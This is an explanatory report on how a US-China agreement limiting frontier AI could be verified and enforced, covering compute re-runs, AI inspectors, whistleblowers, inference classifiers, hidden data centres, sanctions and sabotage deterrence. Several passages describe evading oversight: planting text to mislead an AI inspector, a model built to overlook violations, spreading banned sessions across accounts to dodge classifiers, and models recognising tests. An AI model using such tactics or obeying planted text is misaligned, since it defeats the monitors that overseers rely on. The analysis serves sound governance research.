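An honest re-run can also give a slightly different result. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the owner record the details that determine the order, such as the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip processed together. The method has reproduced the exact rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, but the prototype has not yet been optimised for speed. A mismatch could still come from faulty hardware or a software error, so the two sides would need an agreed way to investigate before either accused the other of cheating.

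The sealed computer holds the most sensitive material, so neither side would want the other to control it. Cankaya proposes at least three small clusters inside the data centre: one that the owner trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. The clusters would repeat the same calculation and release a result only if their outputs matched. The design goal is for the whole system to cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors, but nobody has yet built a complete system to test this.

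Cryptography might remove the need for a sealed room. A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data in it. IFP considers such proofs currently far too slow for frontier AI. Cankaya is more hopeful, because inspectors need proofs only for a sample. Each proof takes 803 seconds on a single GPU for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a site with 200,000 GPUs. If no proofs failed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. But frontier models are much larger, and the proofs can't yet reproduce a chip's exact rounding.

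### An AI inspector that returns only a verdict

Re-running a calculation can show that the owner described it truthfully, but an inspector still has to judge whether it was allowed. A human inspector could do that by reading the code and training data, but could also remember what was in them. An AI inspector could read the same material, answer an agreed question such as "did this run use a banned method?" and then have its memory wiped.

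Nuclear inspectors have used a similar idea. Cankaya describes CIVET, which analysed radiation from a warhead and showed inspectors only whether the warhead had passed, since the full measurements could reveal its design. For AI, Hausenloy and Li have built a demonstration in which Claude examines records of a chip's power use, memory and temperature, then judges whether the chip was training a model and how large the model was. Another prototype, Agentic Witnessing, reads private files and can return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

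An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so a thousand questions could reveal no more than 2,000 bits, or about 250 characters of text. That is far too little to steal a model, but even one answer could give away a trade secret if the question was whether a competitor had adopted a particular training method. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the questions as well as the possible answers.

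The AI inspector is the weak point of this approach. An owner could plant text in its files to mislead the AI, and a government might suspect that a foreign model had been built to overlook certain violations. Running separate inspectors on each side's own computers and comparing their verdicts would help ease that suspicion. The owner would also have to keep its records so that inspectors could examine them again years later with better software, which means a cheater would have to fool future inspectors as well as current ones. IFP nonetheless expects a constant contest between inspectors and the people trying to deceive them, and recommends using several methods and comparing their results.

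### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues organise verification into six layers: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters combined with re-running work, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to be enough to verify compliance on its own.

The layers have different weaknesses. A manufacturer might hide a flaw in its chips, but that would not affect a network tap from another supplier. If the owner fooled all the equipment, engineers who knew about it could still tell the inspectors. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, but they may not be able to share their evidence.

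Suppose that three layers each had a 30% chance of missing a violation. If their failures were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If one trick defeated all three layers, the chance would remain 30%. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but a state that built a secret site would avoid the chip features, taps and sensors all at once. Their scheme is for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it might not catch small research experiments. They warn that states could probably evade the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on them.

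Scher and Thiergart sort their mechanisms by what a government wants to prove. One group locates AI chips, another shows that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and a third shows that a model's test results are genuine. Whistleblowers, interviews and AI inspectors can serve several of these purposes. A negotiator who has already chosen a rule would find this arrangement more useful than the six layers, which are better for finding out how the checks on that rule could fail. They also find that physical access can often replace missing technology. For instance, a government that wants to locate chips could send people to count them and install cameras instead of waiting for chips that securely report their position.

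### Whether the United States can verify Chinese compliance

David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, rejected limits on AI in September 2026, partly because he thought nobody could check compliance. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, contrasting AI with the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The contrast has some force, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show what a data centre is computing.

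Sacks is largely right about agreements that would let data centres keep running and restrict only certain kinds of work. IFP considers none of the main verification technologies mature and says most of the promising ones have no working prototype. The strongest results of 2026 come from single chips, small models and simulations, and nobody has shown that the methods would work against a government determined to cheat.

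Some verification is already possible. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would need little preparation. Inspectors could also confirm that a data centre had switched its chips off, since idle hardware uses much less power. IFP concludes that a reliable agreement made today would probably need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. It worries that without better technology, "pacing" would in practice mean a pause, because a pause is easier to check than a partial limit.

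It is uncertain how long less intrusive methods will take to develop. Scher and Thiergart estimated under two years for one design of add-on processor, but expected most other mechanisms to need years of research. Cankaya wants a system that could be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, once engineers have solved the remaining problems. If governments signed an agreement in 2027, they would probably have to begin with intrusive inspections and replace them as the technology improved.

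Such inspections would have to be reciprocal, since American inspectors could hardly count chips in China unless Chinese inspectors could do the same in the United States. Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that serious talks could begin only after the United States showed that safety rules applied equally to its own companies. In the short term, access to data centres may therefore be a bigger obstacle than verification technology.

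Barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, even by what IFP calls optimistic measures. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led by CAISI with the AI industry, to set goals, fund research teams and give them hardware to test and break. Equipment is a serious constraint, because a single rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. The consortium would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about the use of small clusters and win prizes for cheating undetected or proving that another team cheated. Later it would coordinate the construction of a data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

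American leadership would help bring in the largest AI companies, but it might make China less willing to trust the results. IFP accepts that risk for the sake of speed. It recommends that the two governments use their new dialogue to discuss which technologies each would accept and whether the inspectors should come from the other country or a third party.

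## Verifying research and finding undeclared projects

Meters, chip reports and re-run samples all depend on inspectors knowing about the data centre. Enforcing a ban on certain research would also require finding people and machines unknown to inspectors. Research often needs only a handful of chips, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

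Permitted work can also resemble banned work. Engineers who make an existing model cheaper to run and engineers who make the next one cheaper to train may edit the same files and run similar tests. Inspectors therefore have to rely mostly on what researchers say, write down and run.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with hidden data centres and professional security. An established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek is known to inspectors and generally obeys the law, but has the skill to do banned research, perhaps by accident. Academics with few resources might continue banned research out of conviction, though he expects them to make slow progress unless they find a new approach to AI.

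Inspectors can impose conditions on a company that wants to stay in business, but not on a project they haven't found. Scher therefore sorts 28 mechanisms by their target. Five of them, such as teaching researchers the rules, would make violations less likely but are not verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Mechanisms | Strongest examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering | Small and loyal teams |
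| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | AI-assisted code review, resident auditors | Work that staff do elsewhere |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of inference | Undeclared chips |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for weights and algorithms | Whatever is already public |

### Informants, spies and searches

Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find a covert project. He would model rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A government could afford to offer large rewards for exposing an AI project. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million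 under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A reward of 10% of that cost would be about $44 million.

Money may not persuade someone whose relatives live under the government they would report. Scher suggests offering asylum to the informant's family as well. Even then, an engineer in a Chinese military laboratory would take a much bigger risk than one in California, so whistleblowing might reassure China about the United States more than it reassures the United States about China.

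The number of insiders also matters. Suppose that each person who knows about a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is:

1 − 0.995^n

If each insider independently has a 0.5% chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one of 500 insiders will do so is 92%. It falls to 22% with 50 insiders and about 2.5% with five. The 0.5% is invented, and a government would choose people it trusted, but a project that can manage with a tiny staff is clearly much less likely to be exposed by an informant.

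Intelligence agencies would look for the same project from outside. If they suspected an organisation, they could intercept its communications, recruit sources and follow payments for rented chips or new staff. Finding a project nobody suspects is harder. Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a noticeable physical presence. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will flood the world with disinformation.

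An agreement can make this work easier. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 let each side check the other with its own satellites and sensors, and prohibited interference with them. Agencies could also read what researchers publish, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear science. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and inferred that somebody was building a bomb. A ban on publishing AI research would remove that kind of clue, because all researchers would stop publishing at once. Agencies could still find people who openly published despite the ban.

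The Chemical Weapons Convention offers precedents for more intrusive steps. Its inspectors may interview staff at the sites they visit, and Scher suggests that inspectors also interview AI researchers, perhaps while an official from the researcher's own country watches for misconduct. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever requested one.

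One plausible reason is that a government has to make an accusation to get an inspection, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Routine visits avoid this problem. Between 2011 and 2022 the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities up to 18 times a year, and because both expected the visits, they didn't imply guilt. An AI agreement would probably get more use out of an annual quota of inspections than out of a right to request challenge inspections.

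Research inspectors would also have to move faster than chemical plant inspectors, because a laboratory can delete files in minutes. But researchers usually need to record their ideas and results, so a search may find those records. Scher proposes that an international judge accepted by the host country approve each search. This would make it harder for the host to shield its own laboratories from inspection, or for foreigners to use searches to look for secrets.

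### Auditors and code review at known companies

Companies that wanted to keep serving existing models would have to declare themselves and accept monitoring. As a precedent for placing auditors inside them, Scher cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. These inspectors show that a complex business can operate while giving auditors permanent access. But they are American officials in American plants, and asking OpenAI to admit Chinese officials would be a much bigger demand.

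No auditor could read all the code that a large AI company and its agents produce. Scher therefore proposes that an AI system screen code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only what is relevant to the rules, such as a new training algorithm. Software companies already screen code for bugs and security flaws with automated tools. But somebody might trick the AI, and it would be difficult to prove to a foreign inspector that the screening covered everything. A signed ledger of the company's code would help. Inspectors could compare it with the chips' records of the software they had run, and the company would have to explain any program missing from the ledger.

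Some of the other mechanisms are cheaper. Companies could register research plans in advance, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. This would mainly prevent accidental violations, but a company that skipped registration could not easily call its violation a misunderstanding. Five or more employees from different divisions could also sign regular statements that they knew of no banned research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their company's accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. Scher thinks such statements would do little against a highly competent cheat.

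Outside testers could also check whether models were improving for no declared reason. If an agreement froze both large training runs and research, a sudden jump in ability would suggest that somebody had broken one of the limits. It wouldn't be proof, because researchers can't reliably predict how capable a given training run will make a model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

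### Looking for unknown methods in large training runs

A secret project may discover a better method on a few hidden chips, but it will probably want many more to get the full benefit. An agreement would place most large clusters under monitoring. Inspectors could review the code of each training run on those clusters for relevant methods that were not already known. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks because it could stop a covert team from using the world's largest data centres to exploit its discovery.

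The check is most useful if, as evidence from small transformers suggests, the most important ideas help mainly at scale. It is less useful for catching improvements in training data. A run with a familiar algorithm can still produce a stronger model if someone has found a way to generate better examples, and inspectors would struggle to define such an improvement, let alone detect it. The check also doesn't cover a discovery that a project uses only at its own hidden site.

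### Monitoring inference, and a false-alarm calculation

If a company's chips run a model that can do AI research, inspectors need to know that nobody is using it for banned research. Scher proposes automatic classifiers that read users' requests, the model's answers and its use of tools. AI companies already run such classifiers to catch other prohibited uses, and adding banned research would be fairly easy. But users could disguise their requests, and most sessions would be innocent.

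Suppose that a company handles 10 million sessions a day and that 100 of them involve banned research. The classifier catches 99% of the banned sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

true alarms = 100 × 0.99 = 99

false alarms = 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of alarms that are true = 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1%

About 99 out of every 100 alarms would be false, even though the classifier is very accurate. If each alarm took a person ten minutes to check, the company would need about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days. A large company could afford that. The bigger problem is that strangers would read about 10,000 legitimate sessions a day, some of them containing trade secrets or private problems.

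Counting alarms by account would help a lot. Suppose there are 100,000 accounts with 100 sessions a day each, and one account runs all 100 banned sessions. That account would set off about 99 alarms a day. An innocent account would set off 0.1 on average, and its chance of setting off five or more would be less than one in ten million. If inspectors looked only at accounts with at least five alarms in a day, they would expect to investigate an innocent one about once every four months.

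The errors would not be independent. A student of machine learning, or a company doing permitted work that looks like banned work, might set off false alarms every day. A careful violator could also spread 100 sessions over 100 accounts, so that each account set off only one alarm, which would be hard to pick out from the 10,000 false ones. Grouping therefore works well against careless violators but much less well against governments.

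*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every false alarm caused by a technical fault as a deliberate violation. But if everyone got used to dismissing alarms as faults, a cheat could pass off a real violation as one. The paper cites the overconfident judgement that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as an example of the danger of acting on ambiguous signs. It proposes testing the system beforehand and recording which kinds of false alarm it produces and why. This would help with innocent faults, but a cheat who saw the results would learn which faults to imitate.

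### What changes when AI systems do the research

As long as humans do the research, inspectors can focus on a limited group of people. Estimates of its size range from thousands, if it includes only technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, if it includes every software engineer. Scher considers tens of thousands reasonable. A government that wanted a secret project would have to recruit from this group, and somebody might notice if well-known researchers disappeared from public life.

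Once AI systems can do AI research, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model, but hardly any experts. Suppose eight H100s can run 50 research agents at once, which is a guess. A hidden site using 500 of its 1,000 H100s for agents could then run about 3,100, roughly as many as the few thousand people who work on frontier AI research today. Current agents are much worse than human researchers at choosing what to study. But as the staff shrank, whistleblowers and interviews would become less useful, and inspectors would have to rely mainly on finding the chips.

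A government might get the model by stealing it. Scher doubts that AI companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state. If governments reached an agreement before any model could run research without expert help, better security might keep such models from spreading. If they signed one later, they would have to assume that some copies were already outside its control.

Automation also has advantages for inspectors. AI agents have no private lives, so a company can record everything they do with fewer legal and moral objections than if it recorded its employees. This advantage is smaller when a model works for a customer, because the record then includes the customer's words. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing models to follow agreed principles, including refusing to help violate international agreements. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of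 the time after a few years of work, but might be extremely hard for more capable ones. Even if it worked, it would mainly restrain law-abiding users, since a state with the weights could try to train the model to stop refusing.

### How large a hidden data centre could be

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips is the part of hardware control most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a violation falls. Data centres stand out mainly because of their cooling equipment, and small ones need no unusual equipment. The table combines the paper's estimates with the computation each site could do at 40% of top speed.

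| H100-equivalents | Power | Outward signs | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Experiments of 10^21 FLOP a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 3 days | 126,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 12,600 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost none: it fits in a 12-metre container | 290 days | 1,260 |

Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately conceals them. In one test, a program that examined satellite images identified every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10,000 figure is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Electricity records would be less useful for finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses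 use as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) cannot rule out that a state could deliberately hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think 100,000 would be difficult. They judge that hiding a site underground or in an ordinary-looking industrial building would be easier than hiding one on the seabed, where repairs are very hard and inspectors could watch the few ships able to lay the power cables. They expect an underwater site to be most visible during construction and maintenance, so one that a state finished before an agreement took effect could be much harder to find.

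Another approach is to count chips instead of searching for buildings, which Scher and Thiergart consider more reliable because so few companies make them. Several estimates suggest how many might be missing:

- Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier chips, of which it traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think much of the rest is traceable too, which leaves about a million.
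- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That would be about a third of China's computing power.
- The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.
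- *Additional research for Plan A* cites a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before allowing for the chance that somebody detects it.

These figures measure different things. Smuggled chips have escaped American export controls, but the Chinese government may know where many of them are and could declare them if it joined an agreement. The 98.5% is a forecast of what a determined search would achieve. If it is right, the remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 300,000. That many H100s in one place could repeat the 5 × 10^26 FLOP training run behind Grok 4 in about 48 days. They would draw about 300 MW, so a state hiding them would probably have to divide them among many sites and accept slower training. If the world's stock grew to 100 million chips, the remaining 1.5% would be 1.5 million.

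MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* claims that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* is more cautious. It argues that no single conventional intelligence tool would be enough to expose a determined state's project, but that these tools could reveal it when combined with chip tracking and whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues add further sources of evidence, including records from companies that supply other specialised data-centre parts, and checks for hidden rooms in declared data centres. The case for likely detection is strongest for a large project that has to buy equipment, hire people and keep running for years. No public evidence supports much confidence that a site of 100 or 1,000 chips would be found.

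An undetected site would threaten a complete halt in AI development more than a slowdown in which declared projects continue. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-Chinese deal that would delay superintelligence until 2040 while declared projects continued in the open. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace. The plan would let declared projects add compute but hold back better algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. Under a complete halt, a covert project would have no declared projects to keep pace with, and a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP cap in three days.

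### Surveillance, leaked secrets and legitimate research

Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, says that to track research, governments would follow important AI researchers, define some research as "dangerous or destabilizing", and monitor the researchers' computers and activities. This would give officials detailed knowledge of people who aren't suspected of a crime. An official could use it to find a journalist's source, punish a critic or pass a company's ideas to a competitor. Scher himself warns of political repression, excessive surveillance, leaks and the suppression of legitimate research.

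False alarms do more harm when the subject is a person. Suppose 30 out of 30,000 researchers are breaking the rules, and a lie detector test flags 80% of them but also 10% of honest researchers. It would flag 24 violators and about 3,000 innocent people. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take such tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks a weak signal could still prompt further investigation. That is tolerable only if failing the test has no other consequence, which is hard to guarantee once an employer learns of the result.

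Most of the proposed safeguards, such as automated review, limit what inspectors see. They protect privacy better than having human inspectors read everything, and they reduce leaks but don't eliminate them. For example, a register of research plans would collect in one place what every frontier company intended to try next, which spies would want even more than the code.

Other safeguards depend on the courts and officials who apply them, so the same rule could protect people in one country and intimidate them in another. A judge can refuse a warrant only if the judge is independent. An official who sits in on an interview might be there to protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, or to make sure the researcher says nothing.

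Legitimate research could suffer even if nobody abused the system. Scientists would avoid permitted topics that are close to prohibited ones, and reviewers who feared missing a violation would have a reason to reject permitted projects. Scher expects automated reviews to be much faster than the ethics boards that approve medical studies. Faster reviews would reduce delays, but they wouldn't make scientists or reviewers less cautious. Allowing appeals to experts outside the inspectorate, with a deadline for their answer, would address the problem more directly.

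The mechanisms also differ greatly in how intrusive they are. Whistleblower channels need no surveillance, and Scher counts them among the least invasive methods and the most effective against covert projects. Reviewing large training runs affects a few companies. Monitoring researchers' devices or requiring them to work in secure offices where phones are banned affects thousands of people, and would still miss a secret laboratory whose staff nobody had identified. Governments could therefore start with whistleblowers and training reviews, and monitor individual researchers only after finding evidence that these had failed.

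## Enforcement, withdrawal and the end of an agreement

If inspectors find a hidden data centre, or learn that a government has let a company break the rules, other governments have to respond. A state deciding whether to cheat will consider what it could gain, how likely the others are to catch it in time, and how it expects them to respond.

### How likely detection has to be

The payoff game used earlier gives a rough answer. Take a government that puts the chance of catastrophe from a race at 5%. It gets 3 if both sides comply and 3.5 if it cheats and nobody notices. If the other side does notice, the agreement collapses into a race worth 1.5 to each. With a chance d of detection, cheating is worth on average:

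1.5d + 3.5(1 − d) = 3.5 − 2d

Complying is better when:

3 > 3.5 − 2d, or d > 25%

Automated research could make a secret lead far more valuable. If undetected cheating were worth 7.5, complying would be better only when:

3 > 7.5 − 6d, or d > 75%

Inspectors with a 50% chance of catching a cheat would therefore deter the smaller prize but not the larger one.

Penalties can make up for weak detection. For the larger prize, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating falls from 75% to 50% if penalties reduce a detected cheat's payoff by a further 3, and to 25% if they reduce it by 12. But a penalty deters only if the cheat expects to suffer it. If the chance of detection is 90% and the chance that the others then act is 80%, the cheat faces a 72% chance of a response, just below the 75% needed without added penalties.

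The others also have to detect cheating before the cheat's advantage becomes decisive. After that, the cheat might be able to ignore sanctions or defend its data centres against attack, so discovery would do it little harm. Suppose that the others have a 10% chance of finding a secret project in any given month. Over 14 months, their chance of finding it would be 77%, enough to deter a cheat even from pursuing the larger prize. If automated research let the project finish in five months, the chance would be 41%. If the others also needed two months to agree on a response, they would have to find the project in the first three months, and the chance would be 27%. Automated research could thus raise the chance of detection that an agreement needs while leaving less time to achieve it.

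### Prosecution, accusation and sanctions

| Response | Who could use it | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic prosecution | The violator's own government | Companies and researchers | The government protects the violator |
| Public accusation | Any member | Governments that need others' trust | False charges, exposed sources |
| Sanctions | States with large markets | Economies that depend on trade | They take effect too late |
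| Cut in chip supply | States in the chip supply chain | States that can't make advanced chips | The violator already has enough |
| Shared control over chips | Whoever holds the keys | Declared chips | Hacking or political misuse |
| Sabotage or force | States with strong cyber or military forces | Known sites in weaker states | War |

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each member would have an agency to punish banned research within its borders. They cite as a precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which set fines and prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets without permission. They also suggest that states could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Prosecution can work when a company breaks a rule its government wants to uphold, but it is useless if the government ordered the violation. A government may also go easy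 on a company it sees as a national champion.

A member that suspected another government of a breach would complain to that government and to the Executive Council. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council found a breach, it could require extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

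The United States and China each have a veto in the Council, so either could block a finding against itself or a challenge inspection that might produce evidence for one. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, proposed a Council of 15 members that would decide most matters by majority. Neither country alone could have protected itself under that version, which is presumably one reason it would have been harder to get both to sign.

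Accusing a country of breaking an agreement has often failed to resolve the dispute. For example, the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia accuses the United States of the same (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). An accusation can also serve as an excuse for a country to stop taking part in a treaty. Russia alleged American violations when it suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. Even when an accusation is honest, presenting convincing evidence may reveal how the accuser's spies obtained it.

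Sanctions would include trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans. The UN Security Council could order every country to apply them, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so UN sanctions could be used only against other states. UN sanctions have a mixed record against nuclear programmes. North Korea has kept building nuclear weapons under them since 2006. Iran accepted limits on its programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from most UN sanctions, but this came about nine years after the first of them, far longer than an AI project might need.

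### Cutting off chips, or switching them off

A few countries could cut off a violator's supply of new chips. MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Three Korean and American companies make most of the specialised memory these chips need. China is trying to reproduce each step, but its progress is slow.

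A supply cut would do little about chips the violator already had. A thousand H100s could reach the draft agreement's 10^24 FLOP cap in a month, long before they wore out. The measure is also one-sided, because China could not use it against the United States and its allies. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth minerals, as it did in 2025, but the resulting trade war would not stop the data centre.

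Shared technical control would be much faster. The draft by Scher and colleagues lists one form of it among its possible checks: the Executive Council could disable chips remotely if nobody could verify that their owner was complying. The commentary describes three further options that the draft does not adopt:

- American and Chinese officials install switches in each other's large clusters, with which either country can permanently shut down the other's chips.
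- New chips run only while several countries keep renewing their licences.
- Important data centres are in third countries, which can seize or destroy them if their owner leaves the agreement.

A switch works only if its signal reaches the chip, so a violator could try to block the signal. A licence avoids this problem because it expires by itself, and the other countries need only refuse to renew it. But a technical fault or a quarrel about tariffs could then prevent renewal and stop chips that hospitals and banks depend on. Requiring several countries to agree before a chip shuts down would reduce the risk of abuse, but would also let a violator's allies block a shutdown.

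Neither method would affect chips that lack the mechanism, as almost all chips do today, and somebody might remove or bypass the mechanism where it exists. A government would also have to let a rival switch off much of its own economy. Finke therefore assumes that no such system exists and that states comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Sabotage and force

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, which could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A member could take them without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that a state or company was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. It would have to keep the attack proportionate, state publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and stop once the threat had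 gone. It could not use the attack to change a government or take territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

That review offers little protection against the two founding members. The Council needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. The promise not to retaliate is also hard to believe, because few governments would accept that a rival bombing a data centre on their territory was enforcing a treaty.

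The legal basis is disputed too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how far the article permits pre-emptive strikes, and a training run looks much less like an armed attack than troops massing at a border.

The precedents mostly involve strong states attacking weaker ones. The United States and Israel reportedly destroyed Iranian centrifuges with Stuxnet, a computer worm, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also cites the Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme during the Second World War and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. China or the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which neither Iran nor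 Iraq could do.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

The central proposal of *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is deterrence through the threat of sabotage. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence might gain sole control of it and dominate every other state, or lose control of it and destroy them. Its rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait for either outcome. If every government expects such sabotage, none has much reason to seek sole control.

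The attacks would escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally on targets unrelated to AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues expect treaties to fail unless they are backed by force. They want governments to make these steps clear to each other, build data centres away from cities, and learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also favour joint off-switches and chips that need periodic authorisation, which would make it possible to stop a project without an attack.

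An advantage of deterrence is that it does not require a signed agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could make those threats more stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also prefers deterrence to a race, because under deterrence each side slows the other down instead of speeding itself up.

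Critics doubt that governments could agree on what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested using as the trigger thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would probably take months to produce superintelligence and be visible enough to disrupt. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this trigger is about as late as anyone could react, and that a state could approach it in small steps. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen rapidly, and it is hard to say when a rival would have been justified in attacking.

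A rival may also misread what it sees. In one example from AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service and the United States mistakes this for a rush to build superintelligence. The opposite mistake is to miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the company was well known. A government that fears a breakthrough may attack early, and a rival that expects this has a reason to attack first.

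Sabotage might also only delay a project. Stuxnet probably affected about 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, and a developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the simulated crises that MIRI describes, the United States and China kept sabotaging each other, and both still advanced, though more slowly. A government that expected the project to bring it world domination would probably accept a delay. To deter it, a rival might have to threaten targets beyond the project, which would make war more likely.

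Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that attacks on AI projects could be hard to trace and that a victim might not be able to retaliate. Better defences wouldn't necessarily help. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became immune to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain.

These objections are strong against using deterrence instead of an agreement, but weaker against using it to enforce one, because an agreement can supply some of what the proposal lacks, such as declared sites and a clear limit. MIRI wants limits on activities that other states can observe earlier, such as making advanced chips or gathering them in large data centres. A state that exceeded one of these limits would be further from superintelligence than a state with fully automated research, so other states would have more time to try responses short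 of an attack.

### States that stay outside

A treaty can't create duties for a state that hasn't joined it, but its members can agree on how to treat that state. Scher and colleagues would deny non-members AI chips and the machines that make them. MIRI's explanation of the plan adds restrictions on AI supply-chain raw materials and bans on importing AI services from non-members, so that companies that avoided the rules couldn't undercut those that followed them. The draft's ban on assisting prohibited research would also apply abroad, and a researcher who moved to a non-member state to continue such work would risk arrest.

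The coalition would also reward states for joining. Members could use its computing clusters for socially useful AI, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. The United States and China would pay for much of the early work. Former AI developers could get funding for safer research, which would make it more expensive for outside states to hire them.

If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, the members could use sanctions, cyberattacks and finally force, as they could against each other. They would promise not to obstruct reasonable measures against outsiders. This might keep the members from fighting over an intervention, but it would give them no right that the outsider was obliged to accept.

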